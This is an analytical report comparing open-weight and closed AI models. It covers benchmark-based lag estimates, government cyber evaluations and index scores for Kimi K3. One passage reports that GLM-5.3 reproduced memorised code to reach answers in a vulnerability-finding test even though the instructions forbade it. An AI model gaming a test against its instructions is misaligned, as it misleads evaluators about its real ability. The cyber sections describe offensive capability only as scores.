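The team set thresholds on each benchmark rather than combining the benchmarks into an index. The thresholds were usually every 5 percentage points, starting at 5 percent, but for METR's time horizons they were task lengths in minutes, and for ARC-AGI-2 they were closer together. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, and each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The analysis used about 110 such crossings. The team assigned each lag to the open-weight model's release date and drew a smooth curve through the lags.

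This method gives longer lags than a comparison of the newest models alone. Suppose closed models cross 20, 25 and 30 percent in months 0, 2 and 5, and an open-weight model passes all three thresholds in month 9. The lags are 9, 7 and 4 months, an average of 6.7, even though closed models first reached 30 percent only 4 months before the open-weight model did. The team defends this choice by arguing that the longer gaps existed until that day. Since the team used the same rule for both groups of benchmarks, the rule alone doesn't explain why one group has almost twice the lag of the other.

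Missing results might explain part of it. If nobody ran a strong open-weight model on a benchmark, the measured lag keeps growing until someone tests a later one. The team therefore discarded a threshold if an untested model would probably have changed the lag much. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, made most of these judgements. The team overruled it in some cases, always to accept a threshold it had rejected. The judgements are public, but they are guesses about how untested models would have scored.

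The two groups also differ in subject. Most of the public benchmarks are programming exercises or school-style questions in mathematics and science. The held-out ones include visual puzzles, trick questions, very long stories and tasks that take hours. All the benchmarks the team classed as reasoning are held-out, and these reasoning benchmarks have the longest lags. The data therefore can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject. A cleaner experiment would be to write one set of questions, publish half and compare how later models score on each half.

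Some developers have more access to held-out tests than others. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and the ARC Prize Foundation has to send its puzzles to the companies whose models it tests. This access could help closed models cross thresholds early, which would exaggerate the lag. Several of the older public benchmarks rely on scores that developers reported themselves.

The team found that the lag followed the same trend in both groups, although they share no benchmark. It was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Public benchmarks may therefore show correctly whether open-weight models are gaining or losing ground, even if they understate the lag. Including only Chinese open-weight models made little difference to the results for the period after July 2024.

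### Who runs the open-weight models

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and some hosts introduce software errors or use the wrong settings, which can make the model perform slightly worse than it should.

The problem is likely to affect held-out tests most. To keep the questions from developers, the tests' owners avoid sending them to the Chinese companies' own services. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch (for FrontierMath) all use other hosts that promise not to keep the data. If those hosts degrade the models, open-weight models will look further behind on held-out tests for a reason unrelated to tuning. Testing several hosts helps, but the WeirdML team warns that subtle faults are hard to detect or rule out.

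CAISI downloaded the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran both models on cloud servers it controlled, using the developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2 it chose a compressed version of the weights, apparently the one Z.ai serves to customers. To check for errors, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond and Z.ai's own results on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test.

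The wide gaps CAISI found on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 therefore can't be blamed on a careless commercial host, which suggests that hosting doesn't explain the whole difference between public and held-out tests. But the check used GPQA Diamond and AIME, which consist of short questions, so it could have missed a fault that appears only in long sessions with tools.

Scores depend on the prompt as well as the server. For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. On tests where the leading models are only a few points apart, leaving out such a prompt could considerably overstate an open-weight model's lag.

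### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has attracted more estimates of the lag than any other skill, because defenders want to know how long they have before anyone can run a model as capable as today's closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The paper gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

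The shorter end of the range comes from 70 separate tasks, each testing a specific skill at one of four levels, from technically trained beginner to expert. Models had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The longer lags come from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI estimates that one of these, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models for cybersecurity even then. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on this test must therefore be more than seven months, which is above the headline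 range.

AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The second explanation would fit assessments from outside cybersecurity, such as Lambert's view that open-weight models are less robust in long use.

The reported narrowing since 2025 is harder to assess because AISI hasn't published the earlier results model by model. The new figures are also based on two open-weight models. AISI says its set-up probably underrates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

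CAISI independently matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, which also gives a lag of a little over four months. This agreement between two governments' tests is some reassurance about CAISI's methods, though the institutes are partners and have since run preliminary tests together. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in those tests.

A lag of four months can hide a large difference in capability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps that AISI had recorded in cybersecurity. These releases hardly affected GLM-5.2's backward-looking lag, because GLM-5.2 still matched models from February. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, so part of that extra capability was not available to ordinary customers.

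Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's time-horizon method and estimated that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study used 291 tasks and involved ten security professionals. The time horizon on these tasks has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so by this estimate the best open-weight models could handle attacks about half as long as the best closed ones could. The result may depend on how much text the models are allowed to process. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the model's budget from two million to ten million tokens.

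#### Epoch's Cyber ECI

In October, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored where closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. This estimate uses the Cyber ECI, the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 and re-estimated every test's difficulty and slope. It then held these values fixed and recalculated each model's capability from its cybersecurity results alone. The first version, from June, had about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on one kind of skill, so the October estimate has a much broader basis.

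Epoch scales the cybersecurity scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so readers can't use them to tell whether models improve faster at hacking than at other things. The rescaling doesn't affect a strict lag, however.

The cyber lag is longer than the four-month general lag that Epoch AI found in the spring, but CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity (four months) than overall (six months). Although the dates and models differ, these opposite results are a good reason not to treat cybersecurity as a stand-in for general ability. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its results. The figures for GLM-5.2 in July and GLM-5.3 in October come from different tests, so they do not show that the cyber lag grew.

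A model may still answer unpublished test questions partly from memory. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that remembered code played a part in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach correct answers, even when the instructions forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models rely on remembered code too, so it is unclear whether this reliance makes the lag look shorter.

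GLM-5.3 also completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. On 17 September, CAISI had already called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published through Anthropic, a rival developer.

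### Furniture assembly and FrontierMath

Epoch AI has also measured a skill that few developers are likely to train for. Its furniture test asks models about 60 photographs from three IKEA builds and requires visual and spatial reasoning. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months and that open-weight models were about seven months behind. At that average pace, scores rise about 36 percentage points in seven months. The test is small, and a model that reads images poorly could do badly on it even if it is strong at everything else.

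Most developers can't see the questions in FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, so it could help show how secrecy affects the measured lag. Epoch hasn't published a separate open-weight lag for it. The WeirdML team's estimate of 8 to 10 months includes FrontierMath results, so the doubts about OpenAI's access and about outside hosts also apply to that estimate.

### Well-known benchmarks under one set-up

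Evaluators can also make public benchmarks more trustworthy by running old and new models under the same conditions, as the research firm SemiAnalysis did in August 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods and compares models only on tests that were popular in their own period. This avoids the problem yaroslavvb had when scoring models from 2023 on tests designed for 2026.

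The researchers ran most of the tests themselves and took the other results from Artificial Analysis and a programming leaderboard. Open-weight models ran on the software and hardware in use when they came out, with their developers' recommended settings. In each period, the best result counts as 100, and a model's overall score is the plain average of its results on that period's tests.

| Period | Tests include | First closed leader | Open-weight model that caught it | Time taken |
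|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | School mathematics, trivia, short programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models need to catch the first closed leader halves with each period. By the time they caught up, newer closed models had come out, and this forward-looking lag doesn't measure how far behind those the open-weight models were.

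The halving also depends on which model is used as the starting point for each period. GPT-5.2, released within weeks of Claude Opus 4.5, scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time would have fallen from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

The result for the middle period is just as sensitive to what counts as a match. DeepSeek-R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, and the WeirdML team credits it with crossing several of the same thresholds. On SemiAnalysis's average it was still 12.1 points short, so SemiAnalysis didn't count a match until the updated version in May. Had the original R1 counted, the last two periods would have had nearly equal catch-up times. This helps explain why SemiAnalysis finds that open-weight models are catching up faster, while the WeirdML team finds that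 the lag has grown since January 2025.

Another weakness of setting the best result on each test to 100 is that a new top score can reverse the order of two closely ranked models. Suppose one model scores 40 and 60 on two tests, a second scores 50 and 48, and the best results are 50 and 100. The scaled averages are 70 and 74, so the second model leads. If a new model raises the best result on the first test to 100, the averages become 50 and 49, and the first model leads even though neither model's scores have changed.

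GLM-5.2 appears in enough of these evaluations that their lags can be compared using a single model and release date. Each lag in the table is the time between the release of the closed model that GLM-5.2 resembled or passed and GLM-5.2's own release on 16 June 2026.

| Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1 | GPT-5.4, the first with at least its score | 3.4 months |
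| AISI's separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI's tests overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| SemiAnalysis's tests for agents | GPT-5.2, which it passed | 6 months at most |
| AISI's long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

For this model, the lag doesn't depend only on whether the tests are unpublished. The two lags of about four months and the lag of almost seven months all come from cyber tests, which differ mainly in the length of their tasks. CAISI's overall lag of six months is a poor measure of the lag on a fully held-out set, because it comes from one held-out test and eight public ones.

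Cloutier and colleagues don't treat their own scores as a measure of usefulness. In their third period, the open-weight Kimi K3 has a higher average than Claude Fable 5, but SemiAnalysis still prefers Claude Fable 5 for its daily work. They attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to the kind of training for benchmarks that Lambert describes.

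## One model on several scales: Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, it had caught up with systems that defined the American frontier only weeks before. Kimi K3 was one to three months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and four to six months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both estimates are for the same model on the same date, so the difference must come from the tests in each index and the American models each one covers.

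### The evidence for a closed gap

Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) concedes that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and lists a "noticeable gap in user experience" among its limitations.

The choice of benchmarks suited the model. Of the 35, twelve cover agentic work, twelve cover vision, eight cover coding and only three cover knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 points out that none cover cybersecurity, long-context work or serious mathematics. Moonshot also wrote three of the tests itself.

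The test set-ups also differed. A model doing agentic work runs inside a harness, a program that gives it tools and carries out its commands. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 in its own harness on most of the coding tests and took many rivals' scores from public leaderboards. The harness made little difference on DeepSWE, a programming test, where Kimi K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in the leaderboard's. Zvi objects in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, which typically uses far more text than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol need. Moonshot's table lists those two at maximum effort as well, so the objection is more about cost than fairness.

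The most quoted result came from Arena's ranking for front-end code, where people vote on web pages that models have built. Kimi K3 had 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618. It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. By the Elo formula, its 48-point lead over Claude Fable 5 means winning about 57 percent of votes between the two. On Arena's broader text ranking, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Fortune (2026) reported that Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told his followers that Kimi K3 might be the biggest release of the year.

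In the broadest independent result, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 57 points, third on its index. The Decoder lists Claude Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56. Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's flagship from April, scored about 13 points lower than K3.

### The lag on the Artificial Analysis index

On version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scores between two American record-holders, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, 49 days before Kimi K3, and Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before. These gaps are 1.6 and 1.2 months, as scaling01 reports. GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week before Kimi K3, also scored higher than it, but the calculation excludes Sol because it never held the record.

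Kimi K3's score is nearer to that of Claude Opus 4.8, and interpolation gives a lag of about one and a half months. S-shaped curves fitted to each country's record-setting models are 2.9 months apart. A single strong release moves a fitted curve only a little, so this method is slow to reflect a real jump. scaling01 acknowledges this limitation and left open whether Kimi K3 was a break in the trend or an outlier until there were later Chinese releases to judge by.

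Kimi K3's lag at release is 1.2 months under the strict rule that yaroslavvb had applied to open-weight models a month earlier. The shortest lag in that analysis was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so on this index Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than any earlier open-weight model.

### Predicting an ECI score, then calculating one

Kimi K3 had no ECI score when it came out, so scaling01 first predicted one from its Artificial Analysis score. The two scores are closely related across the many models that have both, but a straight line fits them badly. The line predicts ECI scores that are too high for the weakest and strongest models and too low for those scoring between about 10 and 30 on the Artificial Analysis index.

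The bend arises because the Artificial Analysis index can't go below 0 or above 100, while the ECI has no limits. scaling01 removed it with a logit transform, which reverses the logistic function:

predicted ECI = a + b × ln(x / (100 − x))

Here x is the Artificial Analysis score, and a and b are constants fitted to the models that have both scores. The transform stretches the ends of the bounded scale. Going from 5 to 15 raises the logarithm by 1.2 and going from 50 to 60 raises it by 0.4, so a ten-point gain near the bottom implies three times as much progress in ECI as one near the middle. The transform reduced the average error by 37 percent. For Kimi K3 the formula gave 158.33, with an 80 percent interval of 154.49 to 162.02.

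Converting Kimi K3's Artificial Analysis index score to an ECI score adds no new information about the model. The logit transform preserves order, so converting every model's score would have left the strict lag at 1.2 months. The converted score, 158.33, is the ECI score of a typical model with 57 points on the Artificial Analysis index. It is right for Kimi K3 only if Kimi K3 does as well on Epoch's tests as other models with 57 points.

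It apparently didn't. While scaling01 was writing, Epoch's first results for the model came in, and scaling01 used them, along with some of Moonshot's, to calculate a preliminary, unofficial ECI score directly. The inputs were AIME, GPQA Diamond, two sets of FrontierMath problems, SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), chess puzzles, PostTrainBench, APEX-Agents and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The score was 155.53, with a 90 percent interval of 153.87 to 158.21.

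The direct estimate is 2.8 points lower than the converted one. Mathematics is the most likely reason, since AIME and the two FrontierMath sets are pure mathematics and version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index has no test devoted to mathematics. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. But 155.53 lies well inside the interval of the first estimate, so part of the difference could be random variation.

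Kimi K3's score of 155.53 put it between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Those dates are 161 and 133 days before 16 July, or 5.3 and 4.4 months, which again confirms scaling01's figures. Interpolation gives a lag of almost 5.3 months because Kimi K3 scored only just above GPT-5.3 Codex. A slightly lower score would have put it below that model and changed the range to 5.3 to 7.1 months, since the previous record-holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, was released on 11 December.

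| Index | Kimi K3 | American record just below | American record just above | Lag on 16 July | Lag between fitted trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis v4.1 | 57 | Claude Opus 4.8 (56) | Claude Fable 5 (60) | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI, scaling01's estimate, July | 155.53 | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| ECI, Epoch's score, September | 157.33 | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22) | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | – |

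The last row comes from Epoch AI, which has since published an official score for Kimi K3, using data from 1 September. The official score is 1.8 points higher than the preliminary one, but Epoch had also re-estimated the other models by then. Kimi K3 is still between the same two models, now about halfway, and interpolation gives a lag of 4.9 months instead of 5.3, so scaling01's estimate held up well.

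The official score has a 90 percent interval of 154.74 to 159.70. If the other models' scores stay fixed, the strict lag is 7.1 months at the bottom of that interval and 2.8 months at the top. Even 2.8 months is more than twice the strict lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Which models and which tests make the difference

The two indices don't cover all the same models, and they rank some models differently. Kimi K3 scores above GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, where GPT-5.5 had 55 points in June, but below it on the ECI, with 157.33 against 158.67. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 84 days before Kimi K3 came out, so this reversal alone raises the strict lag from 1.2 to 2.8 months.

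The rest of the difference between the two lags arises because the indices cover different models. Epoch scores GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.4, separately from the ordinary version, which has 156.49 points on the ECI, less than Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis names the ordinary versions of OpenAI's models among its leaders and appears to leave the Pro versions out. Without the Pro versions, the ECI lag would be 2.8 months, measured from the release of GPT-5.5, instead of 4.4. The reversal therefore accounts for 47 of the 96 days between the strict lags on the two indices, and the Pro version accounts for the other 49. People who count only models that ordinary users can afford might reasonably prefer the 2.8-month figure.

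Kimi K3's lead over GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index probably comes mostly from agentic office work. On GDPval-AA, which tests this work and makes up 20 percent of version 4.1 of the index, Kimi K3 has an Elo rating of 1,668 and GPT-5.5 has 1,494. If Artificial Analysis converted these ratings to index points the way it later converted AA-Briefcase ratings, the 174-point difference accounts for about 1.7 points of Kimi K3's two-point lead.

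Kimi K3 was less impressive on other parts of the same index. By Moonshot's own figures, it scored 43.5 percent on HLE, against 49.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 53.3 for Claude Fable 5. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall, it answered 46 percent of questions correctly, up from 33 percent for Kimi K2.6, but its hallucination rate rose from 39 to 51 percent.

The widest gap was in mathematics. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest set, while some American models scored close to 90. Enterprise DNA, which copies Epoch's data, lists Kimi K3 at 72.2 percent on the three easier tiers and 93.1 percent on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA result is close to the 93.5 percent Moonshot published, but nearly all leading models score above 90 percent on that test, so it hardly separates them.

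Kimi K3 can do well on private tests as well as public ones. It came second on AA-Briefcase, a set of entirely private business projects, with 1,543 points, only 31 behind Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). It was far behind on FrontierMath, which is also mostly private, so for this model the subject seems to matter more than whether the questions are secret. On AA-Briefcase, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

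scaling01 considers the ECI the better measure of general capability, because agentic work and short coding tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index and someone chose those weights by hand. In scaling01's view the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness. The criticism is fair, but the ECI probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, which are Kimi K3's weaker subjects. A company that wants a model for office work has more reason to look at the Artificial Analysis figure.

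### Cybersecurity tests and the release of the weights

Cybersecurity is a useful outside check because neither index contains much of it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published a week after the announcement, found the model well below the American frontier and above GLM-5.2.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
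|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | – |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network attack, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network attack, completed runs out of 10 | 1 | – | 6 and 7 |

Step 17 of 32 is less than halfway in difficulty, because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed notes. But the one completed run shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without help.

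The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. They could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. They did not convert the result into a lag in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* places Kimi K3 within the 4-to-7-month lag that AISI had found for earlier open-weight models. That is plausible, but calculating a lag requires knowing which older closed model Kimi K3 matched. According to Clark in *Import AI 465*, AISI had planned to run its earlier tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. Those tests could identify that older model.

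One explanation for the weak cyber results is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a company that copied them would get little useful material on hacking. scaling01 suggests that this is why Chinese models do worse there. This doesn't explain Kimi K3's results on FrontierMath, because closed models don't refuse mathematics. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that distillation can account for the model's performance.

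Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. Until then the model was not open-weight, so it shortened China's lag eleven days before it shortened the lag of open-weight models. Counted from 27 July, its strict lag is 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.7 months on the ECI.

Later results fit the same pattern. Kimi K3 again did well on agentic tests in SemiAnalysis's August comparison. By September it was nine points behind the leaders on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, but both leaders were new models, so the wider gap doesn't mean the July score was wrong.

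### Had Kimi K3 closed the gap, or was it on trend?

Some of those who thought the gap had closed relied on the rankings. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The article's headline puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Even the Artificial Analysis index doesn't support that estimate, because Claude Fable 5 had been ahead for more than five weeks.

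Axios also gave an economic reason. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Claude Opus 4.8, and companies would be able to adapt it and run it themselves. Many buyers may find a cheaper, adaptable model close to the frontier more attractive than the best one. This is a good argument about the market, but it would hold just as well if the model were five months behind.

Zvi, by contrast, put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with six as his best guess, and criticised Axios for declaring the lead gone based on Arena rankings. Zvi quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI use, as saying the model was roughly where he expected on the curve. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated a gap of about eight months, based on the quality of the model's initial training. Clark agreed that China had narrowed the gap, but found Kimi K3 brittle in a way that suggested it had been tuned to benchmarks.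 Clark co-founded Anthropic and Ball works for OpenAI, so both have a commercial interest in how people see a Chinese rival, though Ball's remark favoured the rival.

Epoch's September scores can be used to test the claim that the model was on trend. The table lists the four Chinese models that set a national record between April and July 2026, and the strict lag on the day each was released.

| Chinese record-setter | Released | ECI | First American model above it | Lag at release |
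|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.85 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.00 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.55 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |

Kimi K3 has the shortest lag of the four, but only by about a week. It scored 3.8 points above the previous Chinese record, a large gain. But the American frontier had risen almost as much between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, so China's lag stayed about the same.

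The impression of a sudden leap is also understandable, because China's strict lag on the ECI fell from 7.1 months on 15 July to 4.4 the next day. The earlier figure was that high because no Chinese model had beaten Qwen3.7-Max for eight weeks. The best open-weight model before Kimi K3 was GLM-5.2, and the release of K3's weights cut the open-weight lag even more, from 8.2 months to 4.7.

Two other Chinese models soon scored close to Kimi K3, so it was not the outlier that scaling01 had thought it might be. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.42 on 2 August, less than a point below Kimi K3, and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.18 on 13 August. Neither beat Kimi K3, and by 1 September China's strict lag had grown back to 5.9 months.

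## How the dates compared change the answer

By 1 September 2026, Kimi K3's lag behind the American frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown from 4.4 to 5.9 months, only because almost seven weeks had passed since its release. The calculation date can affect a lag as much as the choice of tests. The choice of release date matters too, because developers often use or announce a model well before anyone else can run it. Forecasts depend on dates most of all. In one forecast from June 2026, open-weight models catch up with closed ones on 3 December.

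### Snapshots and averages

Epoch AI averages the lag over every day of its analysis window, but most published lags are snapshots of a single day. The scores and release dates behind Epoch's May 2026 estimate show how much snapshots can differ. The table applies a strict rule to those scores and dates.

| Dates in 2026 | Best open-weight model | First closed model above it | Lag on first day | Lag on last day |
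|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | o3 (147.27), April 2025 | 260 days | 285 days |
| 27 January to 19 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22), then GLM-5.1 (149.94) | GPT-5 (150.00), August 2025 | 173 days | 255 days |
| 20 April to 28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), November 2025 | 153 days | 191 days |

The lag averaged 213 days over the whole period, with a high of 285 days on 26 January and a low of 153 days on 20 April. Doing the calculation on 27 January instead of 26 January would have cut the reported lag from more than nine months to less than six. GLM-5.1 set a new open-weight record on 7 April but did not shorten the lag, because it scored just below GPT-5.

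The mean of seven months is one month longer than the six months Epoch reports for a strict rule over the same dates. The published scores don't account for the difference, but Epoch may have used a slightly different set of models.

How far a release-day lag falls below the daily average depends on how long the next improvement takes. If an open-weight model has a lag of ℓ days when it comes out, and d days pass before another release shortens the lag, the average over those days is:

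mean lag = ℓ + (d − 1) / 2

Kimi K2.5's lag on release day, ℓ, was 173 days and d is 83, so its mean lag is 214 days, about six weeks more. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 had an average lag of 185 days on their release days, four weeks less than the daily mean.

People also tend to publish comparisons when the gap is smallest, because a strong open-weight release makes them ask whether it has closed. Artificial Analysis reported its six-point gap of 30 April a week after all three leading open-weight models had come out, and scaling01 wrote about Kimi K3 after one day of benchmarking.

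*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) avoids the problem by giving the lag on two dates. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Both figures count from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's score. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) then reported that Kimi had caught up "within 93 days", but catching up had taken 64 days, and the other 29 had passed after the weights came out.

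### Which date counts as the release

Epoch's table lists 20 December 2024 as o3's first publication date and 16 April 2025 as its release date. Counting from publication instead of release would raise the lag on 1 January 2026 from 260 to 377 days, assuming the model OpenAI first described was as good as the one it released.

Open-weight models also have a date when their weights become available. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). For the twelve days in between, it was a Chinese model that people could use but not download. Its lag on the Progress Index is 52 days counted from the announcement and 64 days counted from the weights date.

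During those days, Artificial Analysis classified the model as both proprietary and open-weight. It listed the model as proprietary on its page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. When it announced version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) called it the top open-weight model, noted that the weights weren't out yet, and put the open-weight gap at 12 points. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap would have been about 25 points, because the next-best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, has 33 points in Artificial Analysis' November table and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, has 58.

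Moonshot released the weights as promised, but few people can run a model this large at home. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Most users will still depend on a company to host the model. For them, the release mainly offers a choice of hosts, and they could first use the model on the date it was announced.

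### Mythos Preview and unreleased models

The same question arises on the American side with Claude Mythos Preview, which was in internal use from 24 February and was announced on 7 April with restricted access. It has no official ECI score. Anthropic published a score only on its own version of the index, and scaling01 used that score to estimate an ECI of 161, with a 90 percent interval of 158 to 166.

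| Date in 2026 | Best generally available closed model | Best open-weight model | Point gap | Gap with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.63) | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 7 April | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73) | GLM-5.1 (149.94) | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35) | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | 7.8 | 9.4 |

The last column is approximate because the estimate of 161 is from July and the other scores are from May. Epoch's average gap for January to May is eight points. Counting Mythos Preview from its announcement would add about three quarters of a point to that average, and counting it from internal use would add about one and three quarters.

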